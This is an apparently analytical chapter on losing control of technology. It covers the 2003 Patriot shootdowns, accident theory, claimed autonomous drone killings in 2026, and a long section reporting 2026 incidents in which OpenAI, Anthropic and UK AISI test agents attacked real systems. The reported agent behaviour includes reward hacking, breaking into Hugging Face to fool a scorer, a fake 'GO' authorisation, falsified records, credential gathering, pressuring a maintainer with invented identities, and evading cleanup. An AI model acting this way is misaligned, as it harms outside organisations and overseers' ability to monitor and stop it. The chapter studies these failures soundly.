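The second fatal shootdown came on April 2, after commanders had told batteries to keep their launchers on standby as a precaution. Patriot could then stay in automatic mode without firing until somebody returned a launcher to ready, which was supposed to give people time for a second look. Hawley (2017) recounts in *Patriot Wars* that when a ballistic missile track appeared, the officer directing the battle from battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." He meant only to prepare, but the batteries were in automatic mode, and the first available launcher fired as soon as it was ready. Hawley thinks the officer either didn't know this would happen or forgot it under pressure.

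By Hawley's account, there was no ballistic missile, only a false track produced by radar interference. Ding explains that when several Patriot radars operated close together and followed the same aircraft, their pulses could create such "ghost tracks". A nearby battery therefore could not reliably confirm a track, since its own radar could have helped produce it. The interceptor's own seeker found no missile but did find a US Navy F/A-18, and the pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White, died.

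Earlier accounts describe the error differently. The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, and Hawley's own 2007 report both say that Patriot had classified White's aircraft as a ballistic missile. The difference matters for prevention because a working transponder on the F/A-18 might not have helped if the battery was aiming at a track that corresponded to nothing in the sky.

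Some people in the field already knew about false tracks. The AI Incident Database, which collects reports of harm from automated systems, reproduces a reporter's account of visiting a Patriot command post during the war. Operators were staring at their screens, wondering whether a target was "a figment of a computer's imagination". Then a technician from Raytheon, Patriot's main contractor, ran in and shouted at them not to shoot.

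The Defense Science Board judged Patriot's missile defense a substantial success. Crews engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened defended areas, and none caused damage or deaths. But coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 missions in the same airspace, more than 4,000 for every enemy missile. At that ratio, many of even a very accurate system's alarms will be false. If Patriot had recognized every missile and mistaken only one friendly flight in 10,000 for a missile, it would have raised about four false alarms along with nine real ones, so almost a third of its alarms would have been false.

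### What the inquiries and Hawley blamed

*Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004), a Pentagon news story, reports that US Central Command attributed the misidentification of the downed Tornado to the aircraft's failed transponder and found that the Patriot crew had followed existing procedures. The British inquiry agreed on both points but named eight contributory factors, including those procedures. Patriot's software recognized anti-radiation missiles by very broad criteria, which its makers had based on the many types available worldwide. The inquiry thought the criteria should have been much tighter and based on the missiles Iraq actually had.

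The two governments' accounts are compatible, but which cause is emphasized affects what gets fixed. A reliable transponder would have saved the Tornado, while narrower criteria could also have protected the next aircraft whose transponder failed.

Central Command was harder on the soldiers involved in White's death. *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown*, a copy of an NBC News report, says the command's investigation found that two batteries had taken the jet for an Iraqi missile and that soldiers had violated standard launch procedures. The published summary gave no further detail. An Army board also recommended a reprimand for the officer at battalion headquarters because he hadn't aborted the interceptor in flight. Hawley considered this unfair, arguing that the board was judging with hindsight and that the crews had done what the Army trained them to do.

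Hawley has good evidence about the training. The British inquiry found that the U.S. Army trained crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. He also quotes the Army's own board of inquiry, which criticized "rote drills" and called Patriot too lethal for crews with such limited training. General Michael Vane, who commanded the Army's air defense center, asked Hawley's laboratory how anyone could stay alert through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic".

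Hawley traces the problem to the automatic mode's engagement logic, which came from Safeguard, a 1970s system for destroying Soviet nuclear warheads at the edge of space. Little at that altitude could be mistaken for a warhead, and hesitating could be disastrous. Patriot works lower down, where friendly aircraft, enemy aircraft and missiles mix. Hawley's early studies found the logic too "brittle" for this, meaning it handled unusual or ambiguous situations unreliably. When the Army first fielded Patriot in the 1980s, it told crews not to use the automatic mode.

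The 1991 war changed that, because ballistic missiles arrive too fast for a person to manage each step. Patriot's apparent success against Scuds made the Army confident in the automatic mode. Hawley says the Army then used less experienced crews and trained them less. A series of operational tests had shown that Patriot sometimes misclassified what it was tracking, but the Army and its contractor neither fully corrected the fault nor taught crews about it.

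Hawley's account partly vindicates him. He warned the Army about automatic mode in 1992, and he reports that an investigator later told him his paper had predicted everything. But others also described the tests, the training and the weakness of IFF in their findings. The Defense Science Board said that IFF had performed badly in many exercises and that the board "remains puzzled" about why nobody had produced a lasting fix.

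After the second shootdown, the Air Force barred the batteries from firing without its permission, even in self-defense. This restored human control over each shot, but ballistic missiles often leave too little time to ask for permission. The order in effect took Patriot out of the war, and luckily Iraq fired no more missiles that Patriot needed to stop. The Army later added oversight and taught crews to question Patriot's classifications, but in 2017 Hawley was still seeing similar errors in tests when events departed from the script. He concluded that an automated weapon with a poorly trained crew is in practice fully automated, whatever its official mode.

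### Whether such accidents are inevitable

The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that some technologies will have serious accidents however carefully people run them. These technologies are complex, so their parts affect each other in ways that designers did not plan and operators cannot easily see. They are also tightly coupled, so one failure leads to the next too quickly for anyone to interrupt the sequence.

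When small faults spread quickly, an organization needs central authority and fixed procedures because there is no time to debate. But if faults also combine in unexpected ways, people on the spot need to understand the system and be free to depart from the procedure. Perrow doubted that an organization could manage in both ways at once, so he expected systems with both problems to occasionally fail badly.

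Other researchers replied to Perrow by studying air traffic control centers, nuclear submarines and aircraft carriers, which all do dangerous work with few serious accidents. People in these "high-reliability organizations" pay close attention to small errors, learn from them, and defer to whoever knows most about a problem, regardless of rank. Authority can therefore be central in routine work and local in an emergency. On this view, Perrow had shown that reliability is difficult and expensive to achieve, but not that it is impossible.

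The political scientist Scott Sagan tested the two theories on American nuclear weapons in *The Limits of Safety* (1993). His archival research turned up many close calls, even though the United States had kept thousands of these weapons for decades without an accidental nuclear explosion, a record that seemed to support the reliability researchers. During the Cuban missile crisis in 1962, a guard at a base in Duluth, Minnesota, mistook a bear climbing the fence for an intruder and raised the sabotage alarm. At Volk Field in Wisconsin, faulty wiring turned this alarm into an order for nuclear-armed fighters to take off. Someone drove out to the runway and stopped them.

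Sagan concluded that the history fitted Perrow's theory better. Alarms and backup systems meant to prevent accidents had caused some of the incidents by adding connections that nobody fully understood. Organizations that wanted to protect their reputations had also been slow to learn.

A defender of the reliability school can answer that none of these incidents ended in a nuclear explosion. Ding describes a false alert in 1979, when training data entered the missile warning computers while a circuit was briefly failing, and the United States began preparing to retaliate before people recognized the error. Readers will disagree about whether this shows that the system nearly failed or that its checks worked. Settling the question would require knowing how much depended on luck, which we can't determine from a small number of near misses.

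Of the Patriot shootdowns, Perrow's theory best explains that of the F/A-18. Interference between radars created the false track, and the standby rule, a precaution added after the first shootdown, turned an ambiguous order into a launch. The alarm at Volk Field followed the same pattern. The theory explains the Tornado shootdown less well. Several independent failures did coincide, as Perrow would expect, but engineers had already seen the most important weaknesses in tests, so the accident is hard to call unforeseeable.

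The reliability researchers can point to much that Patriot units lacked. Hawley says the units did not qualify as high-reliability organizations in 2003 and still did not in 2017. Operators moved on before they became proficient, and the Army rewarded them for performing drills correctly. But Ding doubts that better operators would have made much difference, because even an expert would have had about a minute and very little information to decide whether to overrule the software. He also gives an example of local discretion making things worse. The captain of the destroyer USS *John S. McCain* habitually ran its navigation system in a backup mode, partly because he couldn't understand some of the system's automated functions. This removed built-in safeguards, and in 2017 the ship hit a tanker, killing ten sailors.

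Hawley calls the shootdowns normal accidents in Perrow's sense, but also recommends that units become more like high-reliability organizations. These positions are consistent only if the recommendation is meant to reduce accidents rather than eliminate them. Someone who accepts Perrow's argument will then ask whether even a few accidents are tolerable, and might decide against using some weapons at all.

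Ding's explanation starts earlier than either theory, with how the software was developed. Raytheon and the Army developed Patriot's software in a fixed sequence, from requirements to design to testing, and soldiers gave their feedback near the end, when changing the design was slow and expensive. Accident investigators tend to overlook the development stage. Ding notes that the Pentagon's 153-page report on the USS *Vincennes*, which shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, mentions the ship's captain more than 70 times but never names the company that developed the ship's combat system.

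This fits the Tornado well, because testers had found relevant faults years before the war. His evidence for the remedy is thinner, since it comes from scheduling software that the Air Force used in the 2021 evacuation of Kabul. When the software began to fail, its developers, who worked closely with users, made a series of fixes within 12 hours. A weapon is harder to repair this way because its worst fault may appear once, in a minute of combat.

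### Battlefield claims from 2026

In June 2026, Ukrainian drone maker Oleksandr Kokhanovskyy said that autonomous drones had killed Russian soldiers in a test two years earlier. According to Glavcom's *Автономні дрони без пілота вперше знищили окупантів в Україні*, a Ukrainian summary of *New Scientist* reporting, ten small drones with onboard AI flew three to five kilometers to an area near Bakhmut. They then switched to what he called "Terminator" mode, in which they were to destroy whatever their recognition software found. Operators could not see through the cameras or intervene. Piloted drones later flew over the area and found several dead soldiers and a destroyed truck.

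If this is accurate, the operators gave up the ability to observe or stop the weapons and relied only on what they could predict in advance. They could choose the area, but the software determined what counted as a target there.

The evidence is weak because there is no video of the attack, and the deaths are inferred from what the piloted drones showed afterward. Other weapons could have killed people in the same heavily contested area. Lrytas' *Lūžio taškas karyboje* (2026), a Lithuanian account of the same reporting, adds that Kokhanovskyy wasn't at the test, that nobody has named the unit that carried it out, and that Ukraine's defense ministry didn't answer questions about it. He also sells the technology. Tyson's *Ukraine used ten AI-controlled ‘Terminator’ drones to kill Russian soldiers* (2026) states the claim as fact in its headline and calls the deaths the first autonomous killings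 of humans, but a single supplier's account is not enough to support that.

Kokhanovskyy said the technology never went into wide use, because Ukraine's defense ministry bans full autonomy in the final stage of an attack. According to Glavcom, he also said officials were discussing whether to relax the ban. An officer from a drone regiment that had no part in the test said his unit always keeps an operator in control.

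In July 2026, a Russian drone killed three civilians in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia. Homeland Security Newswire's *When Weapons Can Learn, Humans Need to Stay in Control*, an opinion article by the researcher Ayeza Areej, says that the drone carried an Nvidia chip and cameras but apparently had no antenna for contacting an operator. Ukrainian air defense commanders concluded that it had flown fully autonomously.

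If the drone really had no antenna, nobody could have steered it or called it off, but that doesn't explain why it hit those people. Its software might have picked them out as a target. The drone might also have flown to a place a person had chosen beforehand, using its cameras only to navigate, or it might have missed something else. In the first case, it would be an autonomous weapon that attacked civilians, either by mistake or because its makers didn't care about distinguishing them from combatants. In the second, a person chose the target. Examining the software could distinguish between these two cases.

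The dispute about the American campaign against Iran concerns a different arrangement, in which AI helps people find and rank targets and a person approves the strike. Areej reports US Central Command's claim that its forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of Operation Epic Fury, in early 2026, and writes that AI-assisted systems helped them achieve this pace. That is an average of one target every 86 seconds. People could have spent longer than that reviewing each target, because planners may have prepared many of the targets long before, and many people can work at once. Central Command's figure therefore doesn't show how well the targets were reviewed.

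Critics have raised the same concern about a deadly strike on a school in Minab, in southern Iran. *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026) covers a September hearing on military AI before a congressional human rights commission and links to earlier coverage of the school strike. The deaths are not in doubt, but AI's involvement in selecting the school is only alleged. Software could have recommended the building by mistake, but outdated intelligence, human error or a weapon that missed its target could also explain the strike. To show that AI was responsible, investigators would need records of what it recommended, what data it used and what the person who approved the strike saw.

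The witnesses at the hearing made a broader argument that doesn't depend on Minab. Anna Mysyshyn, a Ukrainian researcher on AI governance, told the commission that "the approval button alone does not demonstrate the control". She said that the person who makes the final decision often lacks the time, the information or the ability to challenge a recommendation. The Tornado case supports her, because a soldier made the final decision there too, but had only a minute to make it and was relying on a wrong symbol.

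### Weapons that keep learning

Engineers train most military AI on a fixed dataset, test it, and then leave it unchanged. A continual learning system keeps adjusting to new data after deployment. This could be useful in war, because an enemy changes its vehicles, camouflage and tactics. But it would also make earlier test results a less reliable guide to what the weapon will do.

Suppose a weapon identifies its target correctly in all 3,000 independent tests. By a standard statistical rule, its makers can be 95 percent confident that its error rate is below about one in 1,000. The rule assumes that the weapon in the field is the one they tested and that it faces similar conditions. Once the weapon has updated itself, the first assumption is false. The update may have changed very little, or it may have changed how the weapon treats ambulances, and the old test results cannot show which.

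The enemy would supply some of the new data. Areej points out that an adversary could use camouflage, deception and electronic warfare to distort what a weapon observes and so create weaknesses in how it adapts. The weapon may also get no useful correction when it makes a mistake. If it destroys a civilian truck it had labeled as military, its own sensor data may not reveal the error, and it might count the attack as another success.

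If each weapon learned separately, faults would no longer repeat across every copy, but commanders would have weapons that each behaved slightly differently, and no single test would cover them all. If the weapons shared what they learned, one deceived weapon could pass the fault to the rest.

None of this has been confirmed in combat. Areej says that the Ukrainian and Russian drones were not cases of AI adapting to battlefield data. Armed forces could get part of the benefit more safely by recording data during missions, then having engineers retrain and retest the software before it is used again. That would be slower, and an army whose drones were missing their targets might not want to wait.

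Leaving the software unchanged has its own risks. Patriot's software didn't learn during the Iraq war, so its criteria for identifying missiles remained too broad for that war until people revised them. But engineers can at least test such a revision before a battery has to rely on it.

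## AI agents that exceed their authority

In 2003, Patriot batteries doing the job the Army had given them misidentified friendly aircraft and shot them down. An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a task over many steps using software tools. Even when it reads its situation correctly, it can use means that nobody permitted.

Suppose an army sends an autonomous drone to photograph a bridge, and an enemy radar covers the approach. If the drone destroys the radar to reach the bridge, it has exceeded its authority, even if it then takes good photographs. Photographing the wrong bridge would be an error within its task. Better recognition software would help prevent that error but not the attack, because the drone identified the radar correctly. Preventing the attack requires either limits on what the drone can do or software that reliably abandons the task when it can't be completed by permitted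 means.

The evidence that AI agents exceed their authority comes from cyber tests by commercial laboratories, not from weapons. In these tests, an agent must complete a hacking exercise and prove it by retrieving a hidden piece of data called a flag. To measure a model's full ability, testers often switch off the filters that would block hacking in a public product. They run the agent in a sandbox, an isolated computer meant to keep it away from other systems. In reports on these tests, "believed" and "wanted" are shorthand for what the agents wrote while working and what they did next.

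### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, agents that the AI company OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI gave its account in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and a longer technical report. METR, which evaluates AI systems for dangerous abilities, gave an outside account in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Investigators from METR and one from the safety group Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI studying the agents' records.

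OpenAI had meant most of its agents to work alone. In May, some agents in training began leaving notes for each other in a shared internal service. Later that month, a team at OpenAI noticed the notes, along with internet access that the company had not allowed. A monitoring tool raised another alert on June 27. OpenAI says that responders traced the alert to a test called ExploitGym, and that on-call staff saw no need to stop the run. On July 4, heavy traffic from the agents knocked out the shared service. OpenAI rebuilt it, which happened to erase the notes, and resumed its cyber tests on July 7.

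The next day, an agent stuck on an impossible task posted a request for help in the rebuilt service, and other agents found it. METR counts about 1,200 agents that had used this improvised message board by July 13, posting more than 70,000 messages and files in total. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. METR estimates that 95 percent of the attackers ran on an internal research model that OpenAI did not intend to release, and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol, which the public can use in a more restricted form.

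On July 10, agents gained access to existing Hugging Face accounts. Early on July 11, one of them extracted confidential data from a Hugging Face server, and hundreds of others dropped their projects to join in. By that afternoon they were running their own commands on Hugging Face's machines, and less than 13 hours later they had administrator-level access to several groups of its computers. They ran commands on 41 servers, downloaded four private code repositories, and took credentials and a limited amount of private data. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that the company found no sign of tampering with its public models or datasets.

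The attack faded before OpenAI knew about it. Around 1:30 a.m. UTC on July 12, a large share of the agents stopped at once, including the most important coordinators. METR doesn't know why but suspects that an outside process ended them. Hugging Face locked out the rest on July 13. On July 16, the company disclosed the break-in and attributed it to an autonomous AI system of unknown origin. It also reported the break-in to law enforcement.

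On July 19, OpenAI itself detected suspicious activity inside its research systems, where agents gained administrator control of a group of computers the same day. Investigators connected this activity to the Hugging Face break-in on July 20, and OpenAI publicly disclosed the connection on July 21. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports that Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, did not think OpenAI had acted with malicious intent.

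### What the agents were after

METR concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how ExploitGym would score them. Many had impossible tasks, because the software flaw they were supposed to exploit could not yield the flag. Within hours of setting up the message board, they had worked out the flags by a shortcut. But they had read the published paper on ExploitGym and inferred that the scorer would also check how they got each flag. They hoped that records on Hugging Face of other ExploitGym runs would help them fool the scorer.

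OpenAI's version of the test had no such check. The agents could have received full marks by submitting the flags they already had, so breaking into Hugging Face gained them nothing.

OpenAI gives more weight to a simpler explanation, that the agents were looking for solutions online. This was also the early public explanation. Fortune (2026) reported in July that the models were looking for answers to pass the test. Both explanations describe forms of cheating, and OpenAI also describes how much the agents wrote about the scorer. METR's reading better explains why agents that already had their flags kept going.

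METR's review of the transcripts also has weaknesses. Its team had about 1,300 transcripts, most extremely long, and left much of the reading to AI agents, which made errors the team was slow to catch. The agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the attack, and METR cannot rule out that the agents misled its team. OpenAI also chose which dates METR could examine and was allowed to redact non-public information from the report.

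Nobody at OpenAI told the agents to attack Hugging Face, and some of the agents wrote that doing so was probably unauthorized. OpenAI describes one that paused before running code on Hugging Face's system, correctly noting that its instructions covered the test target and not an outside company. Another agent, which had no authority to approve this, then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first went ahead as though it had received permission.

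Of the 533 agents that METR found active on the message board at the time, more than 90 percent quickly joined the attack. Some agents refused, and a few tried to block the transfer of private data.

OpenAI traces this behavior partly to training. In reinforcement learning, a developer has a model attempt many tasks and adjusts it to make whatever earned a high score more likely. If the score depends only on the result, training reinforces successful cheating as much as honest work. OpenAI found that agents increasingly probed their surroundings for hidden files and test code during one training run that contributed to the research model, and that the training reinforced this. OpenAI had also trained the model to be persistent. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had solved before the incident, and 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board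 were among those 198. OpenAI says it is now training models to report a broken task and stop.

### Incidents at Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute

OpenAI's disclosure prompted a rival, Anthropic, to check its own tests. *Anthropic says Claude models accessed real systems in tests* (Tarre, 2026) reports that the company reviewed 141,006 runs in which its Claude models might have reached the internet. It found three incidents, spread over six runs, in which the models accessed real organizations' systems. The models' instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but the outside test environment was misconfigured.

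IntelliNews' *Anthropic says Claude AI models breached three companies during cyber tests* reports that Claude Opus 4.7 reached a database with several hundred rows of real data and continued its attack after recognizing that the system was real. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package, which 15 real systems downloaded during the hour it was available. An internal research model stopped once it concluded that its target was real.

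The internal model's conduct was close to an error within its task, because its testers had asked it to attack a target they thought was simulated. Opus 4.7 exceeded its authority, at least from the moment it recognized that a system was real and continued anyway.

The earliest incidents dated from April, according to PBS. Anthropic began its review on July 23, stopped all cyber tests that day and had identified the three incidents by July 24. It notified the organizations on July 27. Two of them had not noticed anything, and Anthropic could not reach the third at first.

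The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, discovered its own incident on July 28. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 runs of a hacking exercise with seven models. In ten of them, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organizations. In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and invented several identities to pressure the project's maintainer, who refused the code. AISI contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it and has found no resulting harm.

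AISI had deliberately given these agents internet access, so they did not escape from a sandbox. It had not instructed them to leave outsiders alone, because earlier models had not seemed to need telling. In some runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to conclude wrongly that no permitted solution existed. But agents also went beyond the exercise's limits in runs where they had everything they needed to solve it as intended.

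Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, in nine of its 43 runs, or about one run in five. Anthropic's review found problems in about one run in 23,500. These rates are not directly comparable, because AISI's agents all had internet access, while Anthropic counted every run in which access was possible. So a rate from one test is a poor guide to how often agents would exceed their authority elsewhere.

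METR had already documented dozens of other incidents across the major AI companies, according to The Decoder. METR wants companies to log such incidents systematically and have independent researchers investigate the worst ones, or at least review the findings.

### Whether this was a loss of control

The strongest reason to call the Hugging Face attack a loss of control is that OpenAI found out so late. OpenAI connected the attack to its own agents nine days after it began, when Hugging Face had already ended it and announced it. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI had also missed or failed to act on several earlier warning signs. The agents had also made their own records less reliable. METR found falsified entries in about 7 percent of the transcripts, though the ones it detected were small experiments, and the agents' stated purpose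 was to fool the automated scorer rather than people.

The opposing argument is partly that the tests were unusual. Many tasks were impossible, Anthropic's environments were misconfigured, AISI had opened the internet connection itself, and all three organizations had tested models without their usual safeguards. OpenAI found that its models' tendency to compromise infrastructure can fall more than a hundredfold when they run with the instructions and software that surround ChatGPT. The company had a system for monitoring agents' written reasoning but did not run it on these tests. It says the current version would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. Fortune quotes a Hugging Face employee who studied the attack and thought the agent "wasn't trying to break things". In every case, people eventually restored containment.

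These are good reasons not to expect the same conduct from public products. They don't show that OpenAI was in control in July, because the monitor wasn't running and couldn't warn anyone. Even a hundredfold reduction would leave some risk when one agent's discovery can draw in hundreds of other agents. Impossible tasks and faulty instructions also occur outside laboratories.

In terms of the four abilities, OpenAI failed to predict what its agents would do, and for more than a week it failed to observe what they had done to Hugging Face. It could have stopped them but didn't know it needed to. It kept possession of the models and later locked them away. AISI also failed to predict what its agents would do, but it noticed what they were doing within three days and quickly stopped them.

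Chin and colleagues cite a proposal by Stix and colleagues (2025) to judge loss of control by its severity and persistence. By those measures, the attack was serious for Hugging Face but brief, and far from the catastrophe people often associate with "loss of control".

### The pauses that followed

Nolan (2026) reports that OpenAI afterward paused some training for two weeks and Anthropic for several. OpenAI's pause covered reinforcement learning on the latest models it meant to release. OpenAI also shut down the research model behind the attack and postponed its largest planned training run. In August, it said that many training and testing jobs for Astra, then its next model, would stay paused until they met stricter security requirements.

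On August 26, OpenAI said the large training run was still on hold. The company was using smaller training runs and tests to check its models' behavior and its safeguards, and wanted more evidence that the models would act as intended before resuming the large run. Some other research was slowly resuming under the new controls, while the rest needed more upgrades first.

Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that Anthropic suspended outside cyber tests of its unreleased models and the riskier parts of their reinforcement learning. Most of that training had resumed by September 1, but OODA Loop reported that some high-risk environments remained paused until staff had reviewed them or updated the monitoring. ITPro's *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents* says that Anthropic was lifting the pause on the outside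 tests, but Gizmodo noted that the company's announcement, *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), gave no date. Anthropic said in the announcement that it was still analyzing the incidents.

### The opponent that cannot be stopped

Jacobsen's fear goes well beyond an agent that escapes notice for nine days. For a military AI to become an opponent that nobody can stop, four things would have to be true of the same system:

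- It can do things that people cannot oversee, even with the help of other machines.
- Its aims diverge from its makers' aims.
- It has access to weapons or to infrastructure that people depend on.
- Every means of stopping it fails.

If the four were independent and each had an even chance of being true, the chance of all four being true would be one in 16. Nobody knows the real probabilities, and the four are not independent. A more capable system would probably be better at both gaining access and evading attempts to stop it, so multiplying separate estimates could understate the danger.

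The July attack is fairly good evidence that AI agents can already do more than people can oversee unaided. Hundreds of agents coordinated and exploited previously unknown software flaws. Hugging Face needed AI to reconstruct more than 17,000 recorded events. Its analysts first tried commercial models, but safety filters blocked the attack data, so the analysts had to switch to an open model on their own computers. Checks before a model's release can also miss the problem. Anthropic concedes that its own checks had not warned it of misalignment (behavior at odds with the intentions of a model's makers) this severe.

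But people with working tools could still oversee the agents. OpenAI's monitors flagged the dangerous activity when run on the records afterward. This was easier than catching it live because the investigators already knew what to look for. The agents also misjudged how the test would score them and sometimes got in each other's way.

The agents' aims diverged from OpenAI's, though narrowly. METR and OpenAI both describe agents pursuing a passing score by means they often recognized as improper. OpenAI adds that some agents stopped working on their own tasks and began gathering access and credentials for the group. That is more worrying, because access and credentials would be useful for almost any aim. AISI could not tell when its agent had recognized that it was dealing with real people, so some of the apparent divergence may have been confusion about what was real.

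Simulations closer to war also provide evidence. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) describes an experiment in which five language models played military and foreign policy decision-makers. All five tended to escalate. Peaceful actions were more common than escalation, but most models occasionally chose violent or nuclear attacks. In a later study of 12 models, some disobeyed a supervisor's commands by launching simulated nuclear strikes. Both studies used older models, such as GPT-4 in the first and o1 in the second, and neither involved real weapons. A model might behave better or worse when the stakes are real.

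None of this shows a system with a lasting goal of its own, but Jacobsen's scenario may not require one. An agent that tries to get around every obstacle could be dangerous even with an ordinary goal, as Hugging Face found when the goal was to pass a test.

The evidence on access to weapons is much weaker. The July agents reached companies' computers, which is real access to infrastructure but does not amount to commanding a missile. A military AI might not have to break into anything, because its owners could connect it to weapons themselves. Fujimoto and Benz note that defense contractors have partnered with leading AI companies. They also describe a Pentagon program to link the services' command systems, in which AI would help commanders interpret incoming information. The program's plans include nuclear command and communications, but Fujimoto and Benz do not describe any language model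 that can fire a weapon.

The incidents most weaken the idea that every means of stopping such a system would fail. Hugging Face revoked the agents' access, AISI ended its runs within an hour, and OpenAI shut down the models responsible. The models ran on computers that OpenAI controlled, so it could turn them off once it knew what they were doing. An unstoppable system would need somewhere to run that nobody could shut down. A drone that has lost its radio link may be impossible to recall, but it can fly only until its fuel runs out.

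OpenAI needed several attempts to stop the agents. Its first cleanup, on July 5 and 6, removed the access it had found, but agents were back on the internet by July 8. On July 19, agents from a different internal model regained administrator access using material that earlier agents had left behind. OpenAI reported on July 23 that it had shut down all work involving the family of models behind the attack. It then found another version still running and shut it down on July 29. A developer can't be sure it has stopped every copy of a model unless it knows where each one is running.

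OpenAI now expects its responders to pause an activity that triggers the most severe alerts unless they can confirm within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. That would have been fast enough in the July attack, when the agents took about 11 hours to get from the first stolen data to running their own commands, and most of another day to spread. But if a future agent could do the same damage in ten minutes, then even with every off switch working, responders who took the full half hour would be too late.

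## Technology that passes into other hands

OpenAI could shut down the models that attacked Hugging Face because they ran on its own computers. A developer cannot shut down copies of its technology that other people hold, even if every copy works as designed.

An agency can lose control over who has its technology by deliberately releasing its work, or because a rival copies it or somebody steals it. Private companies can also develop a technology independently, in which case the agency never had that control. When DARPA hands projects over to the armed services, the loss is milder because the technology stays inside one government.

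### The ARPANET and the Morris worm

DARPA paid for the ARPANET, a computer network, so that the researchers it funded could share computers, which were then rare and expensive. The network carried its first message in October 1969. In the 1970s, Vint Cerf and Robert Kahn designed the rules, now called TCP/IP, that let separately built networks exchange data. They published the rules, so anyone could write software that followed them without DARPA's permission.

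DARPA handed the ARPANET over to another part of the Pentagon to run in 1975. In 1983, the Pentagon moved its own operational traffic to a separate network, MILNET, and in 1990 it closed the ARPANET. Few users noticed, because so many other networks had adopted the same rules and joined to form the internet. DARPA had largely deliberately given up control over who used its invention.

On November 2, 1988, Robert Morris, a graduate student at Cornell University, released a worm, a program that copied itself from one computer to another. He later said he had meant to expose weak security without doing harm. The worm checked whether a machine already had a copy, but Morris expected some administrators to fake a "yes", so he had it copy itself anyway one time in seven. That was far too often, and copies piled up until computers slowed to a halt. The usual estimate is that the worm reached 6,000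 machines, about a tenth of the internet, though that figure began as a rough guess.

Morris had failed to predict what his program would do, and then he couldn't stop it. A friend sent out anonymous instructions for killing the worm, but the network was so clogged that the message arrived too late. The Pentagon's operators cut MILNET's connections to the rest of the internet, which protected MILNET but no other network. Stricter rules about who could join would not have helped much, because Morris was a legitimate user.

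Within weeks, DARPA funded the CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University to collect reports of attacks and send out warnings and fixes. The center restored some of the ability to observe what was happening on the network, but it could not disconnect anyone or make them install a fix.

### Armed drones

Drones show how a rival can copy a technology without stealing much. Jacobsen told Brosnahan that the drones DARPA tested in Vietnam were unarmed, and that their operators sat in jeeps at the edge of enemy territory. After the war, the agency's staff wanted to arm the drones and move the operators farther away. In the 1980s, DARPA funded Amber, a drone that could stay in the air for more than a day, and the Predator descended from it. An American Predator first fired a missile in combat in Afghanistan in October 2001.

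The political scientists Michael Horowitz, Joshua Schwartz and Matthew Fuhrmann counted three countries with armed drones before 2011: the United States, Israel and the United Kingdom. Another 18 acquired them between 2011 and 2019, and 11 of those bought from China. Turkey then became a large exporter too.

Some Chinese drones closely resemble American ones, and espionage may have helped. But every government could see from news footage alone that a slow propeller aircraft with a good camera, a satellite link and a light missile was worth having. Much of the remaining work was ordinary aviation engineering.

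The United States tried to restrain the trade. Members of the Missile Technology Control Regime, an arrangement among supplier countries from 1987, are supposed to refuse most sales of drones that can carry 500 kilograms for 300 kilometers. The United States turned down Jordan and other countries, but this did not keep armed drones out. Jordan bought them from China, which isn't a member. In 2020, the first Trump administration loosened its reading of the rules, partly because the United States was losing sales.

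These counts leave out the small drones now used for much of the killing in Ukraine. Soldiers and armed groups attach explosives to cheap quadcopters made for hobbyists, and nobody could list all the buyers.

### EternalBlue

The National Security Agency (NSA), which collects foreign communications for the US government, had a hacking tool called EternalBlue that exploited a flaw in Microsoft Windows. Former officials told reporters that the NSA used the tool for about five years. In April 2017, a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published the tool. Nobody has publicly established how the group got it.

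Four weeks later, an attack called WannaCry used EternalBlue to spread to more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries. It disrupted about a third of the hospital trusts in England and cost the health service an estimated £92 million. In June, a second attack, NotPetya, did about $10 billion of damage worldwide, according to a White House estimate. The American and British governments blamed WannaCry on North Korea and NotPetya on the Russian military. Not all of the damage is due to the leak, since NotPetya could also spread in other ways.

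EternalBlue, the NSA's tool for breaking into Windows computers, worked as its makers intended. It depended on a flaw in Windows, so to keep using it the NSA had to leave every Windows user exposed, including American hospitals and companies. Once the agency learned that the tool had been stolen, it reportedly warned Microsoft, which issued a fix a month before the leak. Many organizations had not installed the fix when the WannaCry ransomware arrived. An inventory check would reveal a stolen missile, but the NSA still had its own copy of EternalBlue after the theft, so it could lose control over who had the tool without noticing.

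### AI from commercial companies

DARPA and other public agencies funded artificial intelligence for decades, but companies now build the most capable models with their own money and sell them around the world. The Pentagon doesn't own these models, so it can't leak or release them, and it has little say over who else buys them.

The company that builds a model can lose control of the same decision. Some developers publish a model's weights, the numbers that training produces, and anyone with suitable computers can then run the model and remove its safeguards. The research institute Epoch AI estimated in late 2025 that openly released models caught up with the best closed ones after about three months on average. A year earlier, it had used a different method and put the lag at about a year. Neither estimate covers the models of 2026, and both rely on benchmarks, which developers can tune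 their models to pass. If the true lag is in that range, restricting a closed model keeps a capability from other people only for months.

DARPA was built on an arrangement in which a program manager decides what to build and a contractor delivers it. The Pentagon's arrangement with an AI company reverses this, as the company offers a finished product, has many other customers and sets its own terms of use.

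### What Anthropic and the Pentagon disputed

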